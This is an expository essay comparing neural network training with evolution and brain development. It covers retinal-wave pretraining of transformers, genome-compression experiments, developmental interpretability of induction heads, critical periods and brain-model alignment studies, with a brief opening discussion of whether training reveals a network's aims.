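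That reviewer suspected that evolution had only pushed the network's activations for different items further apart, which would make any later lesson easier. Mutation might do some of this without selection. In each generation, it added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Over 4,000 generations with parents chosen at random, this would spread the weights by about 0.01 × √4,000 = 0.63, eleven times their initial spread of 0.058. Larger starting weights can change how fast a network learns and in what order. A control with random parents would test whether mutation alone has such an effect. The control the reviewer requested would not, because it passes on learned weights.

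The experiment shows that a starting point can matter a great deal without a visible effect on performance. It doesn't test the argument about aims, because both loops used the same measure of success. In animals the two measures differ, because selection depends on surviving offspring while a brain learns from signals such as pain and sweetness. A closer test would select networks for energy, let them learn only from sweetness, and then offer them sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy.

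### Inferences about aims

| Training compared with | Inference that survives | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Success in training doesn't reveal the aim behind it | A network's aims will stray as far as people's strayed from genetic fitness |
| Learning in one life | Rewards and experience shape aims, so developers can influence them | The aims will be the ones developers meant to reward |
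| Selective breeding | Developers can select against faults they can detect | A well-behaved network has no other faults |
| Evolution, with prompts as experience | What a model does can depend on what it has just read | Fixed weights guarantee fixed behaviour |

The inference in the first row depends only on the four conditions in the food example, so it holds even if Pope is right about everything else. The size of the human mismatch doesn't carry over to training in the same way, because much of it may be due to the loss of each brain's learning at death.

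Before sucralose appears, none of these comparisons can distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), but anyone who reads the two weights can. In a language model, researchers would first have to find which weights play that role. The methods that let them swap "np" and "pd" have not yet found the weights for anything as general as an aim.

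## Brain development compared with training: the newborn visual system

A brain already has a lot of wiring when it starts to learn from the outside world, whereas most networks start training with random weights. Anyone who compares training with learning in one lifetime therefore has to explain where the first wiring comes from. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) argue that much of it also comes from learning, which begins before birth. They trained transformers on simulated activity from the eyes of an unhatched chick, and the transformers developed three features of newborn visual systems. Like Hasson and colleagues, they think brains and networks share one general way of fitting their data.

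### Training on retinal waves

Before an animal can see, cells in its retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye, become active in spontaneous bursts. The bursts spread across the retina in waves, so neighbouring cells tend to be active at nearly the same time. These waves help wire the visual parts of the brain.

Pandey and colleagues used an existing simulator, with settings for chicks, to generate up to 160,000 images of such waves. They trained transformers with four to six layers and 23 to 36 million weights on these images, without labels. Training rewarded a transformer for giving similar activations to the three images in each 300-millisecond window and different activations to images from other times. The researchers then froze the weights and tested for the three features.

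| Feature of newborn vision | Test | Untrained transformers | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stages respond to edges | Lines at ten angles, 10° apart | No layer ordered the lines by angle | Early layers did |
| Later stages respond to shape | 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours | Activations were more alike for objects of the same colour | Activations were more alike for objects of the same shape, especially in later layers |
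| Each stage responds to a larger area than the one before | Which pixels affect the centre of each layer | The area hardly grew | The area grew from layer to layer |

The edge test compared the similarity of a layer's activations for every pair of lines to an ideal pattern, in which similarity halves with each 10° between the lines. In that pattern, lines 10° apart have a similarity of 0.5, and lines 30° apart have a similarity of 0.125.

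This test concerns a whole layer, so it doesn't show that any single neuron detects edges. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and vertical lines give the activations (1, 0) while horizontal lines give (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one kind of line. Rotating the activations by 45° gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), so both neurons respond to both kinds. The similarity between the two patterns is still zero, so the layer would get the same score. A transformer could therefore pass the test and still be hard to read neuron by neuron.

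As a control, Pandey and colleagues reshuffled the images for every pass through the data, and the transformers stayed much like untrained ones. The researchers conclude that the smooth movement of the waves matters. But the shuffled task was almost impossible to learn, because the images that a transformer had to treat as alike changed at random with each pass. Smooth videos of something other than retinal waves would better test whether the waves themselves matter.

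### What the transformers started with

Pandey and colleagues chose transformers because convolutional networks have much of the visual system's layout built in. But their transformers also had some structure before training. Each one received an image as 64 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, which grouped neighbouring pixels, and its layers came in a fixed order. The researchers also chose a training objective that treats successive images as versions of the same thing, because there is evidence that young animals learn this way.

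The simulator supplied the waves, but an animal first has to build a retina that can produce them. Zador gives the retina's wiring as an example of something that doesn't depend on experience. So Pandey and colleagues go too far when they say their results make a central role for genes unnecessary. They have shown that genes needn't specify each edge detector, but a brain might still use genetic instructions for part of a job that learning could do alone.

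The results are also weaker evidence about how transformers learn than they seem. Pandey and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which independent component analysis, a much simpler statistical method, also found edge-like patterns in simulated retinal waves. If very different methods find edges in the same data, the edges are better evidence about the data than about the methods.

The training objective also matters. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly various vision transformers pretrained on large image collections represent the angle of a line. In most of them, the representation grew stronger in the early layers and then weakened, roughly as it does along the primate visual pathway. But in one trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, it was still growing stronger at the last layer. In another, trained to predict one piece of data after another, it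 collapsed about a tenth of the way through the network.

### Zador's calculation

Zador thinks animals owe much of their behaviour to wiring rules in the genome. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from birth. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a young mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Selection favours such inborn abilities when the surroundings stay much the same, because an animal that functions well at birth doesn't have to survive a month of learning by trial and error. Learning is more useful for things that vary. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

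But the genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Naming one target among 10¹¹ biological neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so Zador's list of 10¹⁴ connections is about 620,000 times too long for the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits. He rounds this up to six orders of magnitude, which is fair because the list leaves out the strengths of the connections and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. If the whole genome were used to specify the brain's wiring, it would have about 0.00006 bits for each connection.

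Compact rules are one way to close the gap. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, may consist of many copies of one basic circuit. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) concludes from the gap that development follows orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

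Learning closes the gap just as well. The genome could supply a rule for changing connections and leave the details to the senses. The calculation doesn't show how much of the wiring comes from each source, but it does mean that details specific to one connection among trillions must come mostly from activity, experience or chance. One of Zador's own examples of a short wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, and carrying out that rule takes an enormous amount of learning.

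Zador also suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples, because training has to supply both what animals inherit and what they learn.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works without any training. Zador was one of the researchers. Their main network recognised handwritten digits. A much smaller network played the part of the genome. Every neuron in the main network had a label made of ten 0s and 1s, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the weight between them. The researchers repeated three steps:

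1. Train the main network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the main network's weights.
3. Replace the main network's weights with the ones that the small network produces.

*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the size of each network. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Weights in the main network | Weights in the "genome" | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
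|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights that the small network produced, accuracy on the digits fell to chance. So the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes.

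The compressed networks started out ahead but didn't learn any faster after that. What they inherited didn't always help with a new task. The network for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. The network for photographs did much better on house numbers, where its small genome helped as much as copying all the weights would have.

Many weight patterns in the ordinary digit network resembled whole digits, while those in the compressed network resembled small patches of stripes, which respond to edges at a particular angle and are useful for many kinds of picture. Shuvaev and colleagues found that compression also favored general solutions in a simulated cheetah. Ordinary training often taught it to tumble or slide along upside down, but after compression it ran normally.

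This is some evidence that a small genome makes the resulting wiring easier to read. But the rules themselves may be no easier to read. The small network's 1,973 weights are a compact description of the main network, as Lillicrap and Kording wanted, but they are still unlabelled numbers. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary networks have descriptions this short, because the training repeatedly pushed the main network towards weights the small one could produce.

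The method is unrealistic as a model of biology. Step 2 writes learned weights into the genome, which animals can't do. The eLife experiment on inherited starting weights avoided this. The 322-fold compression of the digit network is also far below 620,000-fold, though Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a genome of this kind can grow much more slowly than the network it describes.

### The body plan of a small language model

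Researchers can watch a network's organisation form much more easily than a brain's, because they can save a copy of the weights at any point in training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this with a two-layer transformer that had eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million weights.

Their method measures how much each head matters to each prediction. They vary the head's weights slightly and record the average loss L on all text and the loss ℓ on one particular token. The head's susceptibility for that token is

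χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose three variations raise L by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise ℓ by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Then ℓ − L rises by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the covariance is about 0.013, and χ is −0.013. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against it.

Each token in its context therefore has 16 numbers, one for each head. Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 tokens so that those with similar numbers were close together. Early in training, the plot was a thin band with different kinds of token mixed together. By the end, it looked like a striped snake, with tokens that end words along its back and tokens in repeated phrases along its belly.

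The repeated phrases reveal a mechanism called an induction circuit. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". A head in the first layer links each token to the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses these links to find what followed "the" last time. The snake grew thicker between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as these tokens separated from the rest. Earlier studies of the same model used other methods and found that the circuit formed at about this time, which is a good reason to trust the plot. The timing is similar in other models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer developed such heads fairly suddenly, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

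The plot also had an unexpected fin, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out on the fin tended to have more spaces before them, so the model seems to count spaces, but Wang and colleagues don't know how. The fin may be large because their way of dividing text into tokens makes separate spaces very common.

They repeated the training from three other random starts. All four models developed a similar snake, including the fin, but used different heads for the induction circuit. The heads in each layer are numbered 0 to 7.

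| Training run | First-layer heads that link to the previous token | Second-layer induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

This is what we should expect if the architecture and the data determine which jobs a network needs done, while chance determines which head does each one. Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random weights. Genes and early growth make the regions of a brain different from the start, and an area that specialises in faces is in roughly the same place in most people. A neuroscientist can therefore use one person's brain as a rough map of another's, whereas an interpretability researcher can expect to find an induction circuit in a new model but has to search again for the heads that form it.

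"Embryology" is also a looser comparison than the pictures make it look. The model had all 16 heads from the beginning, and the snake is the shape of a map of how the model processes text, not of anything in the model.

### Critical periods and blurred pictures

Early experience can have lasting effects on a brain. If a baby has a cataract and surgeons remove it too late, the child may never see well with that eye. In 2019 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported a similar effect in image networks. They blurred the training pictures at first and later switched to sharp ones. If they switched too late, accuracy never fully recovered, even with much more training. Turning the pictures upside down at first did little lasting harm.

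Achille and Soatto, with Michael Kleinman, later found critical periods even in networks with only linear layers. In brains, chemical changes help end critical periods. Linear networks have no such chemical changes, so the same pattern can have different causes.

Starting training with blurred pictures isn't always harmful. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training pictures gradually improved in sharpness, colour and contrast, following human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. These networks relied more on shape and were more robust than networks trained on sharp pictures throughout. Shape-based vision is closer to how people see, but it doesn't show whether the weights are easier to read.

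### Language models and children's brains

Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, compared language models with brain recordings from 46 people aged 2 to 46 who listened to *The Little Prince* in French. Doctors had implanted more than 7,400 electrodes in total to monitor the patients' epilepsy. The researchers could detect information about speech sounds at every age, with no significant difference between age groups. Information about words, such as how common they are, was weaker in children aged 2 to 5 than in older people.

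Evanson and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, before and after training. Training made its activations more similar to brain activity, and the increase was greater for people aged 6 and over than for the youngest children. They take this as a sign that the model and the brain develop in similar ways.

The evidence for a shared course of development is thin because it comes from only an untrained model and a fully trained one. Comparing the two can't show the order in which anything appeared during training. Young children may also follow a long story less well, which would weaken any signal connected with words. A model trained on speech showed no clear effect of age in the same test.

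Other studies followed models through training but compared them with mature brains. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that an image model came to resemble early visual areas first and areas at the front of the brain much later. The time an area's match took to reach half its final strength had a correlation of 0.91 with the area's distance from the primary visual cortex. The areas that took longest also expand most between infancy and adulthood. This may point to a similarity between training and brain development, but simple features would tend to come first in any system that builds complex features out of simple ones.

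*From Language to Cognition*, by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, compared language models of eight sizes, at 34 stages of training, with the brain's language network. Improvements in the match followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for other purposes.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared behaviour instead of brain activity. They tested the order in which language models learn grammatical skills and compared it with the order in which 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years learn them. The models and the children shared some stages but not others.

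Resemblance alone doesn't show that the matching part of a model does anything. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) includes a more direct test. The researchers followed layers 8 to 14 of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, while the model learned to reason, because the human cortex gradually reorganises as children's reasoning improves. They grafted these layers from partly trained versions into the model that training had started from. The grafts improved its results on mathematics problems even before the layers had taken their final form. So these layers contribute to reasoning, but that doesn't mean they develop in the same way as a child's brain.

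### Similar results, different processes

Brains and networks can develop similar parts, at least for early vision, where both have edge detectors and growing receptive fields. The evidence that these parts develop in a similar order is weaker, because most of it comes from adult brains. None of these studies shows that the parts develop through similar processes. Several differences between brain development and training could affect how readable the resulting structure is.

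A young brain grows many more connections than it keeps, whereas ordinary training adjusts a fixed set. This difference probably affects how easily a network can be read. OpenAI's sparse models had circuits that a person could trace, and repeated pruning gave some of Do and colleagues' picture-drawing networks clearly symmetric neurons. Neither method copied how the brain chooses which connections to remove, so we can't infer from these results that pruning makes brains readable.

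Connections in a brain change mainly in response to the cells they join and to chemical signals around them, while backpropagation adjusts weights by working back from an error at the output. Yet both kinds of rule can produce a similar overall layout. Pandey and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation in which retinal waves and a local rule based on the timing of activity at each connection were enough to grow a network that preserved the layout of the retina. A local rule should make it easier to explain why a particular connection changed, but not what that connection does in the finished brain.

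Spontaneous activity is less directly relevant to whether weights can be read as meaningful structure. Retinal waves are training data that a researcher could easily overlook, so someone who found edge detectors in a newborn animal might wrongly assume that genes had specified each one. The origins of a trained network's structure are easier to investigate because an engineer can keep every training example and the random starting weights.

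Training also uses far more data. Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly a million times the few million words from which children learn a language. More examples might lead a network to replace separate mechanisms with a shared one, as Sheppard and colleagues suggest, but they also give it more individual facts to store, so it is unclear whether more data makes the weights easier or harder to read. Less data can still produce activations that resemble the brain's. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that, in every visual area tested, a model trained on a child's visual experience matched brain activity better than another model trained on the same data. When the other model was trained on far more data, though, it gave the best match of all in the higher visual areas.
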